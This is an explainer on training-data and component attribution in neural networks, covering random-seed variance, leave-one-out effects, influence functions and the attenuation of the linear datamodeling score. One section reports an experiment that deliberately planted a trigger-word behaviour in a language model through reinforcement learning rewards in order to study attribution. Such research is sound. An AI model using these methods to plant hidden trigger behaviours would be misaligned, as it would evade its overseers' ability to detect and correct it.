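# Predicting effects on one trained model and on the training algorithm across random seeds

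## What is being predicted when training data change, and when part of a network is disabled?

Data attribution and component attribution are two ways of explaining a neural network's output. Data attribution scores each example in the training data, while component attribution scores each part of the network, such as each artificial neuron. Both kinds of score can serve as predictions. A training example's score predicts how the output would have differed if the network had been trained without that example, and a neuron's score predicts how the output changes when that neuron is switched off. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places data attribution in the training phase and component attribution mainly at test time, when the trained network processes a new input.

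### Training, seeds and outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a number, called a logit, for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the largest logit. Before training, the weights are random and the answers are useless. A training program picks a small batch of labelled photographs and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch, usually until it has gone through the whole collection several times.

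The initial weights and the order of the photographs are random. A random number generator sets both, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Everything else, such as the layout of the network, the size of each weight change and the length of the run, is part of the training algorithm, which turns a dataset and a seed into a trained network. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks, which generally give different outputs for the same photograph. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as a draw from a distribution of possible networks, where the distribution depends on the dataset and the seed determines which network is drawn.

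Statisticians have long measured a data point's influence by deleting it and refitting the model. In the classical definition, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues give it, the influence is a measurement on the original model minus the same measurement on the refitted one. This definition assumes that a dataset leads to one model. That was mostly a safe assumption in classical statistics. When fitting a straight line by least squares, for example, there is normally one best line, which any sound procedure will find. But training deep networks on the same dataset can produce different models.

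The measurement is the model output, a single number computed from a trained network on one test example. It may be the loss on that example. Another common choice is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the incorrect labels. The margin is positive exactly when the network answers correctly. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) prefers the margin to a binary record of whether the answer was correct, because the binary record omits the network's confidence and is poorly suited to the linear predictor used in the paper.

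### One function and four differences

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write f(S, ξ) for the output after one training run on the dataset S with the random choices ξ. They split it into its average over ξ plus a noise term with mean zero. Their subject is data attribution alone, so two arguments are enough for them. To bring in the parts of the network, add a third:

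Let F(S, ξ, a) be the model's output on a given test example after training on S with seed ξ and then disabling the components in a.

When every component is intact, write 0 for a. The test example and the training algorithm stay the same throughout.

A component is any part of the network that one can single out and overwrite. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) used convolutional filters (small pattern detectors inside an image classifier) as components in two networks and rows of weight matrices in a third, which gave between 2,306 and 82,944 components per network. Ablation means disabling components in a trained network. They mostly set the weights to zero, but their definition also covers other ways of overwriting a component, such as adding random noise, so F(S, ξ, a) has a definite value only once the ablation method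 is also specified.

Now let S′ be an altered dataset, usually S with some examples taken out. Attribution methods try to predict what happens to F when S becomes S′, or when 0 becomes a. In each case one can ask about a single network or about the average over seeds:

| | One network (every random choice held fixed) | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training data change from S to S′ | Single-model data effect: F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S′, ξ, 0) | Average data effect: the mean over ξ of F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S′, ξ, 0) |
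| Components a disabled after training | Component effect in one network: F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S, ξ, a) | Average component effect: the mean over ξ of F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S, ξ, a), provided that a picks out the same thing in every network |

A positive value means that the output was higher with the examples, or the components, in place.

Most of the literature on data attribution in deep learning concerns the average data effect, though often without writing ξ. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of a training example on a test example as the probability of a correct answer after training on all the data, minus that probability after training without the example, with both probabilities taken over the randomness of training. This is the average data effect if F is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ilyas, Park and colleagues likewise stress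 that their method concerns the whole class of models that a training algorithm produces, rather than a specific model. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, make a prediction by adding up the scores of the examples that remain in S′. They treat the output as deterministic to keep the notation simple, but note in a footnote that in many settings it is a random variable.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue in *MAGIC* that people often want to know how an example affected a particular trained model, and that an answer about newly trained models does not settle this. They therefore define single-model data attribution, which aims to predict the single-model data effect. This is harder than predicting the average effect across seeds, because perfect single-model predictions for every seed could be averaged to get the average effect, but the average does not determine the effect for each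 seed.

Component attribution normally starts from one network. Shah and colleagues predict a trained model's output after an ablation by adding a constant to the sum of the scores of the components left intact. Their definition doesn't need a training seed because the model is already trained.

### How researchers obtain the true values

To check a prediction about a change to the training data, researchers need F(S′, ξ, 0). The direct way to get it is to remove the examples, retrain from the beginning and evaluate the new network on the test example. Doing this twice with different seeds gives two different numbers, even though S′ is the same both times.

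To measure the single-model effect, researchers have to hold every random choice fixed, and using the same seed is not enough. If the generator shuffles 50,000 examples for S and 49,900 for S′, the two orders may have little in common even from the same seed. The comparison then mixes the effect of the missing examples with the effect of a new order. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by giving each example a multiplier on its loss and removing an example by setting its multiplier to zero. The batches stay the same, and the removed examples contribute nothing. With the initial weights also fixed, the output depends only on the data, and repeating the retraining should reproduce it.

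The runs on S and the runs on S′ can use different seeds when estimating the average effect, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. But the estimate requires many runs. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes roughly 1/σ² runs, so doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 with σ below 0.1 would take millions. They estimated a related quantity instead. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the examples, and for each example compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This uses every run to estimate the effect of every example, but it measures the effect of adding an example to a random subset rather than removing it from the full dataset. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard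 set of small labelled photographs. At 17 seconds each, that is about two months of work for a single graphics processor.

Component effects take far less computation to measure than the effects of training data changes, because the network is already trained. Researchers overwrite the chosen weights and run one forward pass, which computes the altered network's logits from the test example's pixels. Shah and colleagues measured 50,000 random ablations of a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, each disabling a tenth of its filters, without any further training.

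Repeating one of these ablations gives the same number because the weights and input are fixed and the arithmetic involves no chance. Graphics processors can repeat a computation exactly even though they carry out many rounded operations in parallel. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a simple test in which a processor multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times and returns identical results every time. According to the article, all the operations in a language model's forward pass are deterministic in this sense, though people who use a model through a server can still see its results vary. Results can also vary when an ablation adds random noise, because the noise depends on a seed. Neither matters much when researchers set the ablated weights to zero and run the same computation each time on their own machine.

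Retraining and ablation also differ in what happens to the rest of the network, which affects how to interpret their results. During retraining, the remaining examples can make up for the missing ones, and every weight may change. After an ablation, all the other weights stay as they were, still adjusted to the component that has been disabled. Shah and colleagues therefore warn that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. Setting weights to zero shifts the signals inside the network away from their usual range, and the component effect measures the response to that shift. Training a network from the start without the component would be a different experiment, which the table does not include.

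### An invented example with three seeds

In this example, the model output is the margin for the label "cat" on one photograph of a cat. The dataset S holds 50,000 images, and S′ is S without 100 particular pictures of cats. An experimenter trains three networks on S and three on S′, reusing each seed and its batches. In the three networks trained on S, the experimenter then sets the weights of unit 17 (a single artificial neuron) in one layer to zero and measures the margin again. All the numbers are made up.

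| Seed | Trained on S | Trained on S′ | Data effect | Trained on S, unit 17 disabled | Effect of unit 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The hundred pictures raised the margin by 1.2 with seed 1 and lowered it by 0.3 with seed 2. The average data effect across the three networks is 0.4, which is not the effect in any of them. Somebody who owned the first network and relied on this average would underestimate the pictures' effect by a factor of three. For somebody deciding whether to include the pictures when training a new network, the average is the right quantity to use, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

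Pairing runs from different seeds causes a larger error. If a researcher takes the network trained on S with seed 2, retrains on S′ with seed 3, and subtracts, the result is 1.1 − 2.3 = −1.2. The pictures now look as harmful as they looked helpful with seed 1, although their effect was −0.3 with seed 2 and 0.3 with seed 3. The rest of the −1.2 comes from the difference between the seeds. Such mismatches cancel in the average. Pairing the S runs of seeds 1, 2 and 3 with the S′ runs of seeds 2, 3 and 1 gives differences of 0.6, −1.2 and 1.8, whose mean is again 0.4.

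### Which unit is "unit 17" in another network?

The mean of the last column is 0.5, but it is doubtful whether this average is meaningful. The order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 17 under one seed need not correspond to unit 17 under another, whereas training image 17 is the same photograph under every seed.

To see why, consider a layer with n units. Unit j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a fixed function g and passes the result on through its outgoing weights vⱼ, so the layer as a whole contributes

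v₁g(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂g(w₂·x + b₂) + … + vₙg(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Swapping unit 17 and unit 40, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general result, called permutation symmetry, that reordering a layer's units leaves the function the layer computes unchanged. Ordinary training does not favour one order either, since the initial weights of all units in a layer usually come from the same distribution. The role that unit 17 has under one seed may therefore belong to unit 40 under another.

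Averaging over more seeds would therefore not distinguish unit 17 from the other units in its layer. If initialization and training treat all units of a layer alike, each unit has the same distribution of effects across seeds, so the average "effect of unit 17" is just the average effect of a unit in that layer.

Suppose that in the invented example, unit 17 responds to pointed ears in the first network, unit 40 does so in the second, with an effect of 1.4, and unit 5 does so in the third, with an effect of 1.6. The mean effect of the ear unit is then 1.5, three times the figure in the table. Computing this mean requires a rule m that identifies the corresponding component for each seed ξ. The average component effect is then the mean over ξ of F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S, ξ, m(ξ)). *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a rule, aligning hidden units across seeds before comparing their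 weights. But *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found that some units in one network had no close counterpart in another network that differed only in its random starting weights. For single neurons and filters, the average component effect therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the rule and decides how to handle unmatched units. Whole layers are easier to match because the architecture fixes their order, so the third layer of one network corresponds to the third layer of every other network that the same training algorithm produces.

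## How large is the variation between seeds compared with the effect of removing training data?

In the invented cat example, networks trained on the same photographs had margins that differed by up to 1.5, while removing 100 pictures lowered the average margin by 0.4. Real training runs also differ from seed to seed, but how much depends on what one measures. In many standard setups, overall accuracy barely changes, but the answer on a single test example, which attribution methods usually try to explain, can flip from right to wrong. The effect of removing one training example is usually far smaller than that.

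### Where the variation comes from

Two training runs on the same data can differ in their initial weights, the order of the examples, augmentation (random changes to each photograph, such as flipping it, before it enters the network), dropout (switching off random units at each training step) and the hardware's arithmetic. The arithmetic can differ because some operations add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the processor rounds after each addition, so the totals can differ in the last digit.

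*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gave the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds, and trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers with 4,000 runs per setting. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), varying any one of the seeds produced about as much variation in test accuracy as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.160 percentage points when all three varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights did, so fixing the data order and augmentation removed almost none of the variation. Fixing them made more difference in short runs. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points when all three seeds varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did.

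The effects of the different sources of randomness aren't additive because long training amplifies any difference, however small. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a run and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. These experiments repeated earlier work by Summers and Dinneen, who found in 2021 that changing one bit of the starting weights was enough to cause this variation. So fixing the seed may do little to reduce it if the hardware still rounds differently in the first few steps.

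Training is most sensitive to small changes in the weights when they are made at the start. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end with identical batches and augmentations. To see how far the copies had diverged, they mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss of the mixture rose above the losses of the two networks. They call this rise a barrier. Changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, and from the halfway point only very large ones, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

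Part of such a divergence could be a harmless reordering of units. Kwok and colleagues looked for reorderings that would bring the copies back together, but those they found didn't lower the barriers. They can't rule out that a better matching method would succeed, but they think it more likely that the copies learned different functions. A wider, shallower network with a longer warm-up (a period of gradually increasing step sizes at the start of training) was more stable, though a change at the very beginning still made its copies diverge.

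This matters for data attribution because removing a training example is a small, early change. Every image appears once in the first epoch, so in a 64-epoch run, removing one changes the weights within the first 1/64 of training. Even if the experimenter fixes every random choice, the output on a test example may change about as much as it would with a new seed. The result is still the true single-model effect, but much of it may reflect how that one run happened to diverge, and little would carry over to another seed.

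It also means that reusing seeds may not greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the average effect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the output across seeds, and let ρ be the correlation, across seeds, between the output with the example and the output without it. The difference between two runs that share a seed has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so pairing runs by seed helps only if ρ is well above zero. For yes-or-no answers, the rate of disagreement shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ. In the single-weight experiment, the ratio 5.14/5.19 gives a ρ of about 0.01, which suggests that pairing would save about 1% of the runs there. This estimate is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and changing a weight is a different intervention from removing an image.

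Fine-tuning, which continues training from a trained network, starts after the most sensitive phase. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But more pretraining didn't always increase stability. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the checkpoint with 2 million steps of pretraining was less stable on two of the tasks than the checkpoints with 20,000 and 200,000.

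### Overall accuracy and single examples

In the largest of these experiments, Jordan trained 60,000 classifiers for 64 epochs each, using the same design as the 300,000 networks of Ilyas and colleagues. Mean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether some networks were really better than others, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so most of their advantage was luck with particular images. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A thousand runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave almost the same figure, 0.034.

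Removing a large part of the training data has an effect much larger than this small spread between seeds. When Jordan removed a fixed 80% of the training images, mean accuracy fell to 87.5%. This drop of about 7 percentage points is some 46 times the standard deviation between seeds, so one run with all the data and one with the reduced data would have been enough to detect it. Removing augmentation instead lowered the mean by the same amount but gave 3.5 times as much variance between runs. Augmentation therefore makes the outcome of training more repeatable on balance, even though it is itself a source of randomness.

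Accuracy isn't always so stable. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT a thousand times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger one, and most of the larger version's spread reflected real differences in quality between the trained models. The ImageNet networks' accuracy also varied more on sketches, where the estimated standard deviation was 0.257 points, than on the kind of photographs they had trained on.

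On single images, however, the result can depend heavily on the seed. Of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks, 36.2% classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. Jordan also found that a network's success on one image was almost unrelated to its success on another. In 21.83% of runs, the network classified both 776 and 796 correctly, compared with the 21.97% expected if the two were independent. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

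Independent errors largely cancel in an average, which is how accuracy can be steady while individual answers aren't. Suppose that a share εᵢ of the networks misclassify image i. The variance of that answer across seeds is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and if errors are independent, the variance of accuracy over n test images is

(1/n²) [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

For the 60,000 networks, this formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, close to the observed 0.149. This implies that the average variance on a single image is 10,000 × 0.00145², or about 0.021, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.5 points. The standard deviation on a typical image is thus a hundred times that of accuracy, and on image 776 it is 48 points.

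Better training won't remove this variation unless it also removes the errors. Jordan traces the variation to a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Among the images that, for example, 30–40% of networks label "cat", about 30–40% are cats. Suppose the only classes are cats and dogs, and a share q of the runs label certain images "cat". Calibration means that a share q of these images are cats, so a random run is wrong on a random one of them with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of the answer across runs is q(1 − q), half the error rate. A calibrated two-class training algorithm that is wrong 5% of the time must therefore have an average variance of 0.025 on a single image, or a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, whatever the source of the randomness.

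Language models show the same contrast. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training program packed documents into batches. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss spiked during training.

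Seeds agreed much less on individual answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. These results show that models with nearly equal scores can answer many questions differently, but the models are small by current standards, and ten seeds per size are too few to show how often an outlier occurs.

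### Three reinforcement learning runs with identical settings

In online reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the model generates its own training data, two runs that diverge early will then train on different texts.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters so that its cause would be known. Ten ordinary training examples first taught the model to associate two invented words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing QZXBT. The behaviour's strength was measured as the share of 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz" that the trained model answered with QZXBT. Three runs with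 identical settings reached 1.000, 0.400 and 0.700. With 20 prompts, the standard error of each share is at most about 0.11, so the small number of prompts can't explain the gap between the strongest and weakest runs.

Nautiyal's benchmark, BehaviorTrace, then tests whether gradients can pick out the rollouts that display the behaviour. A rollout's gradient is the direction and size of the push it would give the model's weights. One signal is how closely the gradient's direction matches the push towards writing QZXBT, and another is the gradient's size. The score is the probability that a signal ranks a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The scores below are adjusted for fluency (the probability the model assigns to the text), which predicted the behaviour at least as well as the unadjusted gradient signals did.

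| Training seed | Strength of the behaviour | Score of direction (95% interval) | Score of size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Somebody who had run only seed 0 would have concluded that the gradient's size identifies the rollouts and its direction is useless, and running only seed 1 would have led to the opposite conclusion. Some of this instability comes from sampling the responses rather than from the training seed. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. With three seeds and only a few sets of responses, the two kinds of noise are hard to separate. The training logs hadn't kept the original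 texts, so the scored rollouts were new ones from a saved checkpoint. The table therefore measures how well a signal detects the behaviour and is only indirect evidence about which rollouts caused it.

One signal appeared on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had a positive cosine with a target built from responses in which the behaviour occurs (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

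Nautiyal tested the causes themselves in an earlier retraining experiment with a closely matched setup. Removing the rollouts that had received the bonus lowered the strength of the behaviour by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds, while removing equally many others at random changed nothing on any seed. The evidence comes from one author and three seeds, and the runs predate the project's own integrity checks. Still, the effect has the same sign on every seed and is visible in single runs, as one would expect when the removed data are the concentrated cause of a behaviour, although its size varies by more than a factor of two.

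### How many runs does a leave-one-out effect need?

At the other extreme, a researcher removes a single training example and retrains. The resulting change in the output is the leave-one-out effect. To estimate its average over seeds, train R networks on the full dataset and another R without the example, all with independent seeds. If the output has standard deviation σ across seeds on both sides, each mean has variance σ²/R, and the difference between the means has variance 2σ²/R. Its standard error is therefore σ√(2/R). For an effect δ to be two standard errors in size,

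δ = 2σ√(2/R), and so R = 8σ²/δ².

The number of runs grows with the square of σ/δ:

| Size of the effect δ | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| σ | 8 |
| 0.1σ | 800 |
| 0.01σ | 80,000 |
| 0.001σ | 8,000,000 |

With R = 8σ²/δ², the experiment misses the effect half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Making δ equal to three standard errors raises the chance of detection to about 84%, but this takes 18σ²/δ² runs on each side, or 180,000 for an effect of 0.01σ.

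Ilyas and colleagues needed 17 seconds per run. At that speed, one graphics processor would take a month to measure the effect of one training image with 80,000 runs on the full dataset and 80,000 without that image. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every image, but each image needs its own set of runs without it. Measuring the effects of all 50,000 images would take the same processor more than 2,000 years.

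Jordan trained 60,000 networks on the same data. Across these networks, σ is 0.48 for one photograph, image 776, when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a training image raised the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, detecting that effect at two standard errors would take about 18,500 runs with the training image and as many without it. With 60,000 runs of each kind, the noise floor, here the smallest effect detectable at two standard errors, would be about 0.55 percentage points.

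Removing more examples at once makes the effect much easier to detect if the individual effects are in the same direction. If a hundred images each have an effect of 0.01σ and these effects add up, removing all of them has an effect of σ, and 8 runs with the images and 8 without are enough to detect it. This is why one run can be enough to detect the removal of 80% of a training set, while tens of thousands may be too few to detect the removal of one image.

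Training on random 70% subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did in 2020, is another way to reduce the compute needed. After n runs, each example has been included in about 0.7n runs and left out of about 0.3n, so the standard error of its estimated effect is σ√(1/(0.7n) + 1/(0.3n)), or about 2.2σ/√n. Here σ also includes the variation due to the changing subsets. With 4,000 runs, the noise floor is about 0.07σ for every example, whereas 4,000 leave-one-out runs would cover at most 4,000 of the 50,000 examples. The method can detect strong effects, such as that of a rare training image that determines the model's answer on a nearly identical test image, but an effect of 0.01σ is still too small to detect.

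In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh treated the effect of a training example on a test example as a random variable that takes a different value for each trained model. Noise from the initial weights and the batches often overshadowed the effect of an individual training example. For some pairs of training and test examples, the effect was consistent despite the noise, and they recommended using data attribution only in such cases.

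### Is a low leave-one-out correlation a failure of the method?

Noise on this scale complicates the verdict on any method that predicts leave-one-out effects. The best known are influence functions, which avoid retraining by asking how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less. For a dataset of N examples, the predicted change in the output m on removing example k is

(1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ,

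where ∇m is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Neither is true of deep networks in general.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) tested influence functions on networks of various sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the test example and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Basu, Pope and Feizi took the poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining as evidence that the method itself breaks down in deep learning.

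Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the leave-one-out signal exists but is very small. If the noise in a retrained network's output is much larger than the effect of removing an example, even a method that predicted every average effect perfectly would correlate poorly with the results of single retraining runs. On this view, a good method has to match the distribution of retrained networks, and checking it against one network per removed example is a poor test because the method cannot predict the noise in a single run.

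Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset of about a thousand concrete mixtures and their measured strengths. The network has 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and about 34,000 weights, and it trains for 580 steps. They removed one training example at a time, retrained with many seeds, and compared the network's output on a fixed test example with the predictions. For individual networks, the correlation was close to zero, because the outputs varied widely between seeds and their distribution was almost the same whichever example was removed. The means over seeds did differ slightly, and the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The original and retrained networks used independent seeds, so this result didn't depend on reusing seeds.

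The experiment shows that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the method is bad, because the correlation rose from near zero to near 0.9 with no change to the method. It also suggests testing other cases by increasing the number of seeds. If noise is the only problem, the correlation should keep rising towards 1, but if the method itself has errors, it will level off below 1.

This experiment is weaker evidence about influence functions in the networks that worried Basu and her co-authors. Its predictions came from unrolled differentiation, a method that takes more compute and follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In another experiment on UCI Concrete, the two methods'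 predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training. But none of this tests whether the methods still agree in a deep network that stops training early. Noise alone doesn't obviously explain why the accuracy of influence functions would depend on depth and weight decay, unless these also change the noise. Both sides could be right if noise hides a signal that influence functions would predict imperfectly in deep networks even without it.

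Larger training sets are the other difficulty, because the influence of one example shrinks in proportion to 1/N. By the formula above, 300 runs on each side are enough to detect effects of about 0.16σ, so the effects in the concrete experiment were probably roughly that size. CIFAR-10 has about fifty times as many training examples, so if σ stayed the same relative to the other quantities, its leave-one-out effects would be fifty times smaller and would take 2,500 times as many seeds to detect, or several hundred thousand for each removed image. Repeating the concrete experiment on even a modest image classifier would therefore take more compute than most researchers have. They usually remove a large random part of the training data instead and score the predictions over many such subsets.

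## How does seed noise lower the scores of data attribution methods, and can it be corrected?

Two random halves of a training set differ in thousands of examples, so swapping one for the other changes a network's output far more than removing a single example does. Ilyas and colleagues used random subsets in 2022 to build predictors called datamodels. A year later, Park and colleagues used the same design for what is now the standard test of data attribution methods. Seed noise still lowers scores on this test, but the reduction follows a simple formula, and researchers can estimate it and correct for it.

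### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a network's output on one test example from the list of examples in its training set. To build datamodels for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues drew random halves of the training set, trained one network on each half, and recorded its margin on the test image. They then fitted a score for each of the 50,000 training images so that the scores of the images in a subset, plus a constant, approximate the margin after training on that subset. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the scores. Datamodels fitted without the penalty to 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than datamodels fitted with the penalty to 10,000 networks.

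Each subset got only one training run. This is enough for fitting, because each training image appears in about 150,000 of the runs and the seed noise largely averages out of its score.

Checking the predictions takes more runs per subset. Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged their margins, and these averages had a correlation above 0.99 with the predictions. However, this correlation pools many test images, and some images have much higher margins than others whichever subset the network trains on. A predictor that always gave each image's usual margin would therefore also have a high correlation. Measuring how well a method predicts the effect of the training data requires comparing subsets separately for each test image.

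### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) makes this comparison. Park and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data.
2. Train five networks on each subset, with different seeds.
3. For one test example, average the output over the five networks, which gives 100 averages.
4. For each subset, add up the attribution method's scores for the examples in it, which gives 100 predictions.
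5. Rank the averages, rank the predictions, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation).

They repeat the last three steps for 2,000 test examples and report the mean. A method that puts all 100 subsets in the right order scores 1, and one whose order is unrelated to the true order scores about 0. Since only the order counts, overestimating every effect tenfold does not change a method's score.

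The predictions are sums of individual scores, which limits what they can represent. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, for example, removing either copy alone may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and no pair of individual scores can represent this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that sums can lose such joint effects, and that predictors that take the whole subset as input preserve them better. The best possible LDS may therefore be below 1 even without seed noise.

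The LDS compares predictions with the output averaged over all seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes this average in its definition of the LDS. The LDS therefore tests predictions about the training algorithm, though the same correlation can test predictions about a single model if the experimenter fixes every random choice.

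Averages measured over a finite number of seeds still contain noise. Bae and colleagues used between 5 and 100 runs per subset, depending on the experiment. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which studies image generators, used 64 subsets with three runs each.

### The attenuation formula

Let μ(S′) be the output on the test example after training on the subset S′, averaged over all possible seeds. A single run gives μ(S′) plus noise, which has mean zero and variance σ². Let s² be the variance of μ(S′) from one random subset to another. This is the signal that an attribution method tries to predict. The noise-to-signal ratio is

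λ = σ²/s².

Averaging R runs with independent seeds reduces the noise variance to σ²/R. Across subsets, the averages then have variance

s² + σ²/R = s²(1 + λ/R).

Now let G(S′) be the method's prediction. The noise is unrelated to G, so the covariance of G with the averages is the same as its covariance with μ. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The noise leaves the standard deviation of G alone and multiplies the other one by √(1 + λ/R), so

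measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Charles Spearman described this lowering of a correlation, known as attenuation, in 1904. Vary and colleagues apply his result to the LDS. Drawing more subsets makes the measured correlation more precise but does not change the attenuation, which depends only on λ and the number of runs per subset.

To estimate λ, they trained many networks in three settings, each network on a random half of the training data. They trained a small image classifier (ResNet-9) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last three columns below give the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, which is 1/√(1 + λ/R).

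| Setting | Subsets × seeds | Test examples | Median λ | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds | Ceiling, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 × 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 × 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 × 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, λ is 3.43, which means the output's standard deviation across seeds is 1.85 times its standard deviation across random halves of the training data. With only one network trained per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.48.

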